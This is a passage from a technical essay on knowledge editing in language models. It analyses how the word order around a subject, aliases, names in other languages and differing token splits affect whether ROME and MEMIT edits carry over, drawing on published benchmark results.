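| Template | All facts about John Smith | Facts about different people |
|---|---|---|
| "{subject}'s {relation} is" | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the {relation} of {subject} is" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

When the relation comes before the subject, changing the relation moves John Smith's key about 40% as far as changing the person does. If all keys have about the same length and the keys of different people are roughly perpendicular, this corresponds very roughly to a cosine similarity of 0.84 between John Smith's keys for two different relations.

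This separation appears to help with the collision. Dong and colleagues edited batches with average key distances of about 0, 10 and 25, and success rose with the distance. The relation-first template gives a distance of roughly 10 for a single subject, so editing several facts about one person should work better with the relation first, though still not as well as editing facts about different people.

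Words before the name can move the key even when they have nothing to do with the relation. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to CounterFact prompts for LLaMA-2. The key's normalised similarity to the original, which corrects for C as the match score does, fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 89.8% and MEMIT's from 99.3% to 92.3%, so most edits survived a sizeable loss of similarity. This fits the earlier point that a target value is often stronger than necessary. The 10.5 in the table therefore isn't evidence that the key represents the relation in any useful sense, since other words in front of the name might have moved it just as far.

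A relation-first prompt can also end with the subject. Arabic, for example, can leave out "is", so the name of the city may directly follow the equivalent of "The capital of France". The last subject token is then also the token where the model predicts its answer, although these were two separate sites in the causal traces. The edit's vector is already at that token, so attention doesn't need to move it there.

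Putting the subject at the end of the prompt makes the edit easier to write, but possibly worse. If the new capital is Lyon, ROME's search could produce a target value that simply makes "Lyon" a likely next word after "France". That value might do little for "France has as its capital", where the answer comes several tokens later, and it might make the model continue "We flew to France" with "Lyon". The penalty against essence drift might not prevent this, because it covers only the prediction after "France is a". No published experiment seems to have tested this.

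### Editing in one order and asking in the other

Suppose the key for France is p in a subject-first text and q in a relation-first text. An edit stored at p gives the relation-first text a match score of pᵀC⁻¹q / pᵀC⁻¹p. An edit stored at q gives the subject-first text a score of pᵀC⁻¹q / qᵀC⁻¹q. Only the denominators differ, so an edit can carry over well in one direction and badly in the other. For example, with invented values of 4 for pᵀC⁻¹q, 5 for pᵀC⁻¹p and 8 for qᵀC⁻¹q, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 respectively.

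The target value can also cause problems because the search finds it with one particular prompt, and later layers may use that vector less effectively when the relation appears in a different position in the sentence.

No published study seems to compare edit success by whether the subject or the relation comes first, in any language, so the evidence is indirect. The closest test is the paraphrase score of Dong and colleagues, who edited with "John Smith's doctoral advisor is" and then tested with "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is". With 100 different people, MEMIT's success fell from 100% to 77% in GPT-J and the smaller Qwen model, from 99% to 84% in the larger Qwen model, and from 99% to 91% in Llama-3-8B. But the new template also adds words and drops the possessive, and they didn't test a paraphrase that keeps the subject first, so some of the loss might have occurred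 without any change of order.

CounterFact includes edits written with the relation first and tested with at least one paraphrase that puts the subject first, as in the Gazi University record. ROME's high paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL therefore covers at least some edits of this kind, which is encouraging, although CounterFact's criterion for success is lenient. Someone could sort the existing records by word order and report the scores separately without running new edits.

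Geva and colleagues sorted CounterFact prompts by whether the subject or the relation comes first, but they did so to study how unedited models recall facts. Information about the subject reached the end of the prompt in the same range of layers in both orders. Edits rely on the same route, so this is mild evidence that a change of order doesn't stop edits from reaching the end of the prompt. Blocking attention to the relation did more harm, and did so across more layers, when the relation came before the subject. They attribute this to the first position in the text, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J predict much worse when the end of the prompt can't attend to the first token, whatever that token is.

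Word order varies more between languages than within English. Turkish and Japanese put the possessor first, as in "France's capital", while Spanish and Arabic normally put it last, as in "the capital of France". In the same edit, the subject would therefore tend to come before the relation in Turkish and after it in Spanish. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traced fact recall, not editing, in several languages with different word orders. In EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, early MLP layers at the last subject token mattered in much the same way across languages, including Turkish and Korean, which put the verb last. In XGLM, another multilingual model, this effect was absent even in English.

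Their test covers fewer word orders than the list of languages suggests. A left-to-right model can only complete a sentence that ends with the object, so they had to leave out all other templates for EuroLLM and XGLM. Japanese normally puts the verb after the object, and only 42 Japanese facts remained for EuroLLM and 6 for XGLM, too few to analyse. If edits behave differently in verb-final languages, this study probably left out the sentences that would show it.

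### A name at the very start of the text

Sometimes a single ROME edit ruins a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, compared CounterFact edits that do this with 1,000 ordinary ones. They traced the difference to the denominator of ROME's update, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗, which was tiny in the bad cases:

| Model | Denominator, ordinary edits | Denominator, ruinous edits | Perplexity before editing | Worst perplexity after a ruinous edit |
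|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 69 | 26,085 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49 | 25,909 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33 | 10,575 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.)

ROME's formula uses the same k∗ throughout, but its official code uses a key averaged over prefixed texts inside (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ and a key without any prefix everywhere else. The two keys are usually similar enough that the difference doesn't matter. But in nearly all the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, where the unprefixed key is completely different from the averaged one.

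With the code's mixed keys, every key's match score has the wrong denominator. If the correct denominator for these names is about the usual 9.60, the scores in GPT-2 XL are 240 times too large, so an unrelated key that should get 1% of the edit's change gets 2.4 times the full change. That would explain why inserting a false fact about one name damages unrelated text.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the first token's key is unusual because it is the only token that can't attend to any other. In support of this, they found that the keys looked normal again when they put random text in front of the problem prompts, and that the first token isn't unusual in the encoder of T5-3B, which reads in both directions. Llama 2 avoids the problem because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, so the name is never first. Without that marker, Llama 2 collapses too.

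The position of these names also suggests how the stored key treats the words before the subject. If the code computed its unprefixed key from the bare name, any one-token name would be the first token, and edits with prompts like "The capital of France is" should ruin the model too, but almost none did. The code therefore seems to compute the key from the prompt itself, so relation words that come before the subject affect the stored key.

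Using prefixed keys throughout prevents the collapse, with perplexity never rising above 71 in GPT-2 XL on the same cases, but the edits then mostly fail. On the cases that had caused collapse, efficacy was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama 2. The edits fail because of the same mismatch between prefixed and unprefixed keys. A test prompt that starts with the name produces the unprefixed key, which has a match score of about 0.004 (0.04 divided by about 9.60).

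Yang and colleagues therefore also put a random prefix before such prompts when using the edited model. Efficacy then rose to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but success on paraphrases stayed low at 16.9% and 32.9%, compared with 41.9% and 50.0% for ordinary edits. The prefix didn't help in Llama 2, where efficacy was only 12.7%. Llama 2's problem cases, which make up only 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records, follow some other pattern that they couldn't identify.

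This rarely affects chat assistants, because their input usually starts with a system message or formatting tokens. It matters more for researchers who test base models on bare prompts that begin with a one-word name.

### When the question is an instruction

People mostly ask a chat model questions or give it instructions, while editors usually write facts as statements. "Apple's chief executive is" becomes something like "Tell me who runs Apple", which puts different words before the name and moves the relation from one side to the other. Liu and colleagues, who found that edits recalled in the original wording often fail on instructions, measured this with 2,000 instruction-style queries on S2RKE, where each subject has several edits:

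| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| RoSE (their method) | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Much of MEMIT's failure here comes from several facts sharing one key, not from the instructions. MEMIT-Merge largely removes that conflict, which is why it recovers 25 points in Qwen and 39 in Llama. The words around the subject may therefore account for a good part of its remaining errors.

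The improvement from MEMIT-Merge to RoSE is better evidence about those words. RoSE replaces C with the identity matrix, which makes the edit less sensitive to small shifts in the key. It also searches for the target value using several phrasings of each fact instead of one. Removing either component lowered the scores. The identity matrix helps because the name's key shifts a little when the words before it change. Using several phrasings probably also helps when the words after the name change, since they can't affect the key but can affect how later attention uses the edit.

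A single edit has a larger tolerance radius than several edits to one subject, so an instruction should disrupt it less, but Liu and colleagues report no instruction scores for single edits.

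## Aliases, abbreviations and names in other languages

The tests so far changed the words around the subject's name but not the name itself. Liu and colleagues found that the key changed little in such cases, while the keys of different subjects were nearly perpendicular. An alias falls somewhere between these two cases, since it refers to the same subject but the model computes the key from different tokens. Nothing in a ROME or MEMIT edit links the two names, so the edit affects a text that uses the alias only to the extent that the alias's key resembles the stored one.

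### When two names might share a key

Some aliases have much more in common with the original name than others. The pairs below come from alias tests in *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) and *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Name in the edit | Alias in the test | What the names share |
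|---|---|---|
| Liu Song dynasty | Former Song dynasty | The last two words |
| PRDM16 (a gene) | PR domain containing 16 | The final number |
| Geotechnical engineering | Geotechnics | The first few letters |
| Prince (the musician) | Prince Roger Nelson | The alias begins with the whole original name |
| Table tennis | Ping pang | Nothing |

A shared ending helps an alias match the edited name because the key comes from the last token. Both names of the Song state end in "dynasty", and in both cases that word can attend to "Song". But by the edited layer, attention has also brought in the words that differ, "Liu" and "Former". If a shared ending were enough for a high match score, an edit would also apply to unrelated subjects whose names end in the same word.

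The two keys may also be similar because the model has learned that both names refer to the same thing. If the vector for "ping pang" gains many of the same attributes as the vector for "table tennis" (rackets, China, the Olympics), the two should become more alike from layer to layer. But Geva and colleagues found the attributes most visible in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, whereas ROME edits a middle layer, where the vectors may not yet be similar enough for the edit to carry over. A model could therefore answer questions correctly under both names and still have quite different keys for them at the edited layer.

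An alias that extends the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" extends "Prince", has a route to the new answer that "ping pang" lacks. In "The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is", the vector at "Prince" can't depend on the later words "Roger Nelson", so its key is the same as in "The sibling of Prince is", and the edit adds its full vector there. The model would normally get the answer from "Nelson", whose key may not match. But attention in the layers above the edit can still copy the added vector from "Prince" to "Nelson" or straight to the end of the prompt.

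Abbreviations are probably among the harder cases. "HSHT", which Chen and colleagues list as a name for the Helen Sawyer Hogg Telescope, shares no words with the full name. The model can connect the two only if the abbreviation appeared often enough in its training data.

### How much an alias test changes the picture

CounterFact's paraphrase score doesn't measure this, because its paraphrases keep the subject's name. Yao and colleagues point out that most rephrased questions in other tests also keep the name and mainly reword the relation. They therefore added a test called "subject replace", with 293 records based on zsRE, in which they replaced each subject with an alias from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or with a synonym written by GPT-4 where Wikidata had no entry.

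They compared ROME and MEMIT with fine-tuning of a single layer and four other editors on GPT-J:

- MEND trains a separate network that turns a gradient into a weight change.
- SERAC keeps the edits outside the model, and a classifier decides whether a question concerns one of them.
- T-Patcher adds a few neurons to the last layer.
- IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact into the prompt, along with worked examples.

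The first three score columns in the table come from zsRE questions. The last column shows how often answers about neighbouring subjects stayed the same on CounterFact.

| Editor | Edited question | Reworded question | Alias | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2% | 94.9% | 37.4% | 93.6% |
| MEMIT | 99.2% | 87.2% | 27.7% | 97.2% |
| MEND | 98.2% | 97.7% | 42.5% | 93.8% |
| SERAC | 90.2% | 90.0% | 17.8% | 98.9% |
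| Fine-tuning | 54.7% | 49.2% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
| T-Patcher | 97.1% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 8.4% |
| IKE | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.8% | 35.6% |

Rewording the question lowers ROME's score by about 4 points, while using another name for the subject lowers it by about 62. Some of the larger drop may be due to the questions themselves, because several alias questions also reword the relation, sometimes badly. For example, "Table tennis was formulated in?" became "ping pang, that originated in?". But rewording alone lowers the score so little that the new name must account for most of the drop. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters compared with GPT-J's 6 billion, the alias scores were only slightly better, at 44.6% for ROME and 31.0% for MEMIT.

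Methods that don't store a key have this problem too. SERAC has the lowest alias score of all, presumably because its classifier often fails to match a question that uses another name to the stored edit.

The last column shows that the three editors that do well on aliases also damage neighbouring facts the most. An editor that gives the new answer to almost any question of the same kind will pass an alias test without having linked the two names. This probably explains the result for fine-tuning, which even scores higher on aliases than on the questions it was trained on. T-Patcher's 96.7% is suspect for the same reason, although it left the answers to unrelated zsRE questions mostly unchanged. IKE is a more mixed case, because the new fact is in the prompt and the model can use whatever it knows about the alias.

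### Why RippleEdits found almost no problem

Cohen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the other facts it should. For example, it tests whether giving Prince a new sibling also gives Prince Roger Nelson that sibling. Every relation has one fixed template, so an alias question differs from the edited prompt only in the name, whereas a CounterFact paraphrase keeps the name and changes the wording around it. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, far higher than for most other kinds of implied fact.

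In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) later tested the same methods on 120 edits from the same benchmark's Popular subset, which covers widely known subjects, and got lower scores.

| Study | Model | ROME, aliases | MEMIT, aliases | Cases that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-J | 37.4% | 27.7% | No filter stated |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-NeoX | 44.6% | 31.0% | No filter stated |
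| Cohen and colleagues | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | at least 86.8% | at least 86.8% | Successful edits, and queries the model could answer before the edit |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 53% | 22% | No filter stated |
| Cao and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | 73% | 79% | No filter stated |

The filter in the last column probably explains most of the disagreement. An alias query presumably passed it only if the unedited model gave the old answer when asked using the alias, so Cohen and colleagues tested only aliases that the model already connected with the fact.

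The closest comparison is for ROME on GPT-2 XL, because both studies used the Popular subset. In Cao and colleagues' results, 96% of edits succeeded, so dropping the failures would raise the alias score only from 53% to about 55%. The requirement about prior answers removes many more cases, since 71% of the Popular test queries for GPT-2 XL met it. If that share also holds for alias queries, and every discarded query would have failed, then a filtered score between 86.8% and 100% corresponds to an unfiltered score between 62% and 71%.

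The same calculation for the first LLaMA model, where 87% of the queries remained, gives 76% to 87%. Cao and colleagues measured 73% on LLaMA 2. In the subsets with recent facts and randomly chosen subjects, only about a third of GPT-J's queries remained, which would lower its score to roughly 29% to 34%. That is close to the 37.4% and 27.7% that Yao and colleagues found on the same model.

These estimates are rough because the surviving shares are averages over six kinds of query, and some of the discarded alias queries would surely have succeeded. Lenient scoring probably accounts for part of the remaining gap on GPT-2 XL. Cohen and colleagues let the model generate up to 20 tokens and counted the answer as right if any name of the new object appeared among them. The model could also write the subject's usual name within those 20 tokens, and the edit would then take effect.

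The scores of Cao and colleagues also have problems. IKE reached only 1% on aliases in GPT-2 XL and 5% in LLaMA 2, compared with 88.8% in the study by Yao and colleagues. The models differ, but a method that puts the new fact into the prompt should not fail so completely because of a second name. It seems more likely that the two tests build the prompt differently. Another method, which changes activations while the model runs, scored 100% on aliases even though only 2 of its 120 edits had worked. Its alias score may have counted only the successful edits, in which case the scores of Cao and colleagues aren't all comparable. I would therefore not put much weight on the exact values of 53% or 73%.

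The filtered score shows whether an edit reaches aliases that the model already understands, and RippleEdits suggests that it usually does. This is mild evidence that the keys for well-known aliases converge, at least enough to change the answer. The edit may also carry over because many of the aliases contain the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does. The unfiltered score is closer to what users would experience, since they may ask about a subject by any of its names.

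Analyzing the wrong answers could help separate these explanations. If an alias fails because its key doesn't match, the model should give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures per model and found that, after ROME edits, the models still gave the old answer in 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, they gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or none. But the sample covered all kinds of queries, most of which involve an extra step of reasoning, so it is weak evidence about aliases in particular.

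### UniEdit and edit sentences that contain the alias

UniEdit is much larger than the other benchmarks, with 311,142 entries from 25 domains, and it mixes alias questions with several other kinds. Its alias results can be harder to interpret because the edit may already mention the alias. For example, the sentence for one edit reads "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of", and the alias test then asks about geotechnics.

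Adding another name in brackets should help some editors much more than others. IKE shows the model the whole sentence, and SERAC can compare a later question with it. ROME gains almost nothing if the marked subject is "Geotechnical engineering", because the key at "engineering" can't depend on the brackets that follow. ROME does use the complete sentence when it searches for the target value, but it stores the resulting vector under the key for "engineering".

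The paper's main text shows alias scores only in a chart, where most editors do worse when a question combines an alias with other difficulties. The overall generality score can't be used as an alias score because it also covers reworded, reversed and multi-step questions. It is also lenient, since it only requires each token of the object to be among the model's top five predictions.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
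|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.0% | 33.0% | 51.8% |
| ROME | 35.8% | 45.3% | 51.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 37.2% | 43.9% | 55.1% |
| SERAC | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| IKE | 76.5% | 79.1% | 89.5% |

ROME adds 8 to 12 points in the two older models and none in Llama 3.1, where about a quarter of its edits also failed on their own prompts. SERAC scored only 17.8% on the aliases tested by Yao and colleagues, but here Chen and colleagues trained it on UniEdit, whose examples include aliases. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a classifier can learn to recognise alternative names if its training data contain them. ROME has no comparable training stage, and its key depends entirely on what the model already does with the name.

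### Names in other languages

Translation affects some names much more than others. "Albert Einstein" has the same spelling in English, French and German, so only the words around it change. Those words can shift the key a little, as they do within one language, but most edits should still work. "Germany", "Deutschland" and "Allemagne" are different strings, as are "Tokyo" and "東京", which also use different scripts. An edit made with one of these names can carry over to its translation only if the model has brought the two names to similar states by the edited layer.

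The traces of EuroLLM by Fierro and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same layers for the same job in several languages, which is encouraging. But they don't show whether "Germany" and "Deutschland" produce similar keys in those layers.

Even with a perfect match, the answer could be wrong. ROME searches for a vector that makes one string likely, such as "Paris", but a Japanese question about the Space Needle calls for "パリ". If the later layers treat the vector as representing the city, they may produce the Japanese name. If the vector mostly promotes the English word, the model may write "Paris" in the middle of a Japanese sentence or give the old answer. The test's designer then has to decide whether "Paris" counts as correct in that sentence.

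A test could separate the two problems by sorting edits according to which names change in translation:

| Subject's name | Object's name | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both languages | Same in both languages | Later layers don't use the edit properly when the relation is in another language |
| Different | Same | The subject's new name doesn't match the stored key |
| Same | Different | The target value is tied to one spelling of the answer |
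| Different | Different | Any of these |

None of the alias tests above directly measures how often an edit made in one language works in another, and they contain translated names only by accident. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 RippleEdits queries by hand and found three (1.5%) that were ungrammatical, all containing a name in a language other than English. "Ping pang", for example, is a romanised Chinese name that ended up in an English question. Chen and colleagues list the restriction to English as a limitation of UniEdit, and Yao and colleagues say multilingual editing needs more work. Low scores for unfamiliar aliases suggest that an edit may not carry over to other languages, particularly when the subject is obscure and its foreign names are rare in the model's training data.

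### Different subjects with similar names

An edit can also affect a subject it wasn't meant to change. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The prompt "The sibling of Prince William is" begins with the same words as the edited prompt, so the model computes the same vectors up to "Prince" and the edit adds its full vector there. The same thing happens in "Prince Roger Nelson", where it helps the edit carry over to the alias. Whether the model then names Carminowe as William's brother depends on how much the later attention layers read from "Prince" and how much from "William".

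Two subjects with the same name are even harder to edit separately. An edit about one John Smith applies to every John Smith, unless earlier words in the text move the key far enough from the one used in the edit.

The finding that keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular is only limited reassurance here, because Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues mostly compared subjects with dissimilar names, and two subjects picked at random rarely have similar ones. The exceptions that Hu and colleagues found were in the first layer. In the middle layers, where ROME and MEMIT write their edits, an edit to one subject is most likely to affect another when the two are successive versions of one product, because their names share most of their words and the subjects share most of their attributes. If the keys of two such versions had equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the identity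 matrix replaced C, an edit to one version would add half of its vector whenever a text mentioned the other. That could well be enough to change the answer, given how much slack some target values have.

This weakens Liu and colleagues' case for dropping C from the update, because the keys of subjects with similar names probably aren't perpendicular. The extra weight that C gives to small differences between keys is harmful when the difference comes from a reworded question, but could be useful when it is all that distinguishes two products. Replacing C with the identity matrix might therefore improve alias scores but also cause more edits to affect similarly named subjects.

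Standard specificity tests would probably not reveal such errors, because they don't select for similar names. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects are chosen because they share the old answer, and UniEdit's control questions because they overlap with the edited fact. A better test would check every edit on the subject's aliases and on other subjects with similar names, and report both scores together. An editing method that simply applied its edits more broadly would score higher on the aliases but lower on the other subjects.

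### Writing the edit once for each name

The simplest remedy is to edit each alias as a separate subject. MEMIT can write many keys at once, and an alias with a distinct key would get its own entry. Aliases with similar keys should cause less trouble than several facts about one John Smith, because their target values all lead to the same answer. If MEMIT has to compromise between those values, the result should still point in roughly the right direction.

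The number of extra edits seems manageable. Cohen and colleagues made their alias queries from the names listed in Wikidata, averaging 4.7 per edit for popular subjects and 1.3 for randomly chosen ones. Covering 1,000 popular facts and their aliases would therefore take about 5,700 edits, fewer than the 10,000 that MEMIT wrote into GPT-J with good results. However, each extra edit adds small unintended changes that accumulate, and a short alias such as an abbreviation may also be the name of something else.

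Editing a fact under each of a subject's names also requires a list of those names. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms because Wikidata didn't cover all of their subjects, and no database records every nickname, misspelling or new abbreviation.

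## The same name split into different tokens

Changes much smaller than an alias can also change the key. Lower-casing a letter or dropping a space leaves a name recognisable to readers but can split it into different tokens. The stored key comes from the last token of one split, so the edit carries over to another split only if the model computes a similar key from the new tokens.

### How one name gets several splits

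Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large corpus into a new token. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a given string always gets the same split, called its standard tokenization. Common words usually end up as one token and rare names as several. In GPT-style tokenizers a space belongs to the word that follows it, so a name after a space and the same name after a quotation mark are different strings.

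*What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) lists the splits of "PlayStation" in one such tokenizer, including these:

| How the name appears | Tokens |
|---|---|
| PlayStation, after a space | PlayStation |
| PlayStation, with no space before it | Play + Station |
| playstation, after a space | play + station |
| PLAYSTATION, after a space | PLAY + ST + ATION |
| PLayStation, after a space | PL + ay + Station |

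The last subject token can therefore be "Station", "station", "ATION" or the whole name. It can also stay the same while the tokens before it change, as in the second and fifth rows. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives another example from Llama 2 7B, which splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i" but "hawaii" into "ha", "w", "ai" and "i".

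Other everyday variations also change a name's tokens. In "Space-Needle", the second word no longer follows a space, so it is tokenized differently than in "Space Needle". A typo tends to break a word into more, shorter pieces, because the misspelled string is rarely in the vocabulary. A name at the start of a text also has no space before it, so its first token can change. This is separate from ROME's problem with first tokens.

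Whether an inflected ending causes trouble depends on the language. The English possessive causes little, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits off "'s" and the key at "Smith" can't depend on what comes after it. But Finnish attaches its endings directly to the name. "Ranska" (France) becomes "Ranskan" in "the capital of France", and "Helsinki" becomes "Helsingin", which also changes a letter of the stem. An editor that finds the last token by counting the tokens of the bare name may pick the wrong one.

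### How early layers put a name together

The starting vector of "ATION" contains almost no information about a games console. Any similarity to the stored key must come from the layers below the edit, where attention brings in information from the earlier tokens and the MLPs turn the combination into a representation of the name. Researchers call this process detokenization.

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied how detokenization, the merging of a word's tokens into one representation, begins in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They examined only the model's weights, without running it on any text. They split the first layer's attention scores into six terms, one of which compares two tokens regardless of their positions. In one attention head, when the current token is "iens", this term is highest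 for "sap" and "Al" among the 50,257 possible earlier tokens, completing "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". On average, the head ranked frequent word pairs above other pairs with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens.

So even the first layer tends to bring "Michael" into the vector at "Jackson". But this preference is for pairs that are common in ordinary text, so it may not help with the unusual tokens that a typo produces. The analysis also covers only attention in one layer of one small model.

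Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the rest of the process in twelve models. They took English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, cut them into pieces, and measured how similar the last piece's vector became to the whole word's vector near the end of the network. They copied activations from a split with high similarity into one with low similarity. In Llama 2 7B, when two splits differed only in their first piece, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between them. When the splits differed only in their last piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models.

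Llama 2 sometimes fails to assemble a word from its tokens. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model makes nearly the same predictions as it does for the whole word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". For the fifth of splits most similar to the whole word, the model's top prediction matched the whole word's in 78% of cases, compared with 24% for the least similar fifth. Busigin and Pinter needed a whole-word token for comparison, so they couldn't study names that always take several tokens.

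Feucht and colleagues studied such names at the token where ROME writes. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a token or its neighbours from the token's vector. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens throughout the early layers. But at the last subject token of 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama 2 7B completes correctly, their accuracy dropped sharply within those layers. Llama 3 8B showed the same effect. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, the vector seems to no longer encode either "Star" or "Wars". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a representation of the film series overwrites the two tokens.

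This is encouraging for edits, because two splits of a name are more likely to produce the same key if the model discards the pieces. But Feucht and colleagues probed only standard tokenizations, and a model could lose track of the pieces and still produce different vectors for different splits. Their prompts also covered only facts that the model knew, which leaves open what happens with obscure people or invented towns.

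### Whole words recovered from splits and typos

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model recovers a word that has been split or misspelled. They cut single-token words into two to five pieces, or introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a character. At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word's input embedding than to any other token's.

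Words that always take several tokens have no such embedding. For these words, the researchers inserted the last token's vector into a prompt with an instruction to repeat a word, and checked whether the model produced the right word.

| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at one layer or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words cut into pieces | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
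| Words that normally take several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because the test was different. The typo row matters most for ordinary text. The representations of about a third of the misspelled words weren't closest to the intended word at any layer, so an edit could easily miss a misspelled name.

Kaplan and colleagues also asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It answered 95% correctly with the names intact and 88% with each name split in two. When they cancelled the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, in only about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they cancelled the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs. So the model can usually find a fact from a split name, and it relies on a few MLP layers to do so. The experiment doesn't show whether the split name and the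 intact one have the same key.

Unedited models can also answer many factual questions correctly when all the words in a question are split into unusual tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split text more finely than the tokenizer would. On WikidataQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 73.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 78.6% to 66.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 73.2% to 44.4% in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct.

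Models without instruction tuning had much more trouble generating text. They seemed to understand the input but treat it as misspelled writing and imitate it until their output was nonsense. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the usual models for editing experiments, are not instruction-tuned, so a wrong answer from them after an unusual split could come from this imitation rather than from a failed edit.

### Is the name complete when the edited layer reads it?

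If two ways of splitting a name give the same vector at the input to the edited layer's MLP, their keys are identical and the edit carries over in full. If the model hasn't finished combining the name's tokens by that layer, the key shifts and the edit should weaken as the match score falls. A half-combined name doesn't necessarily score 0.5, because the vector passes through a matrix and a nonlinearity before it becomes the key.

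Two papers let us compare the layer where a model combines a word's pieces with the layers where edits are made. For words split into two, three and four pieces, Busigin and Pinter report the first layer after which the last piece's vector carries most of what the model needs to represent the whole word. They set the threshold at 80% of the gap between bad and good splits. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) lists the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

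| Model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces | ROME edits | MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 13–17 |
| GPT-J | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3–8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4–8 |

These counts start from zero. Meng and colleagues call the GPT-2 XL layer 18, most likely because they count from one.

Two-piece words are ready well before the edited layer in all three models, so ROME edits should mostly survive such a split. With four pieces, the threshold falls on the edited layer itself. That threshold is measured after the layer's MLP has added its output, but the MLP computes its key earlier, when the name is probably still incomplete. The same applies to three pieces in Llama 2. Edits should therefore weaken as a name breaks into more pieces, which tends to happen when it contains a typo or a run of capitals.

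MEMIT may be less fragile in some models because it spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, layers 6 to 8 come after the threshold for four-piece words, so about half of the change should still be applied even if the key doesn't match at all in the lower three edited layers. In GPT-2 XL, no edited layer comes after that threshold.

The problem could be worse than the table suggests, because a vector can carry enough information for later layers to finish the word before it resembles the whole word's vector. In the tests of Kaplan and colleagues, the last piece's vector in Llama 2 matched the original word with high accuracy only from layer 8 onwards, and accuracy peaked around layer 15, far above ROME's layer 5. But this test may be too strict, since it compares the vector with the word's input embedding, and even an intact word's vector moves away from its embedding in later layers.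 None of these studies compares the keys of two splits at the edited layer, which is the comparison that matters.

Capitals may also affect the edit after the MLP has added its vector. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that language models without a reasoning phase pay more attention to a phrase in capitals when the surrounding text is in lower case. So a name in capitals could have a lower match score but pass on more of the edit it receives. However, the extra attention didn't reliably improve accuracy in their tests, and they didn't study edited models.

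### Tests of edits on different splits

*The Tokens Remember* (2026), the one direct measurement of edits under different splits, supports the prediction that edits partly fail when the name is split differently. It reports that a substantial share of non-standard tokenizations brought back the old answer in every combination of five models, six datasets, and six editing and unlearning techniques.

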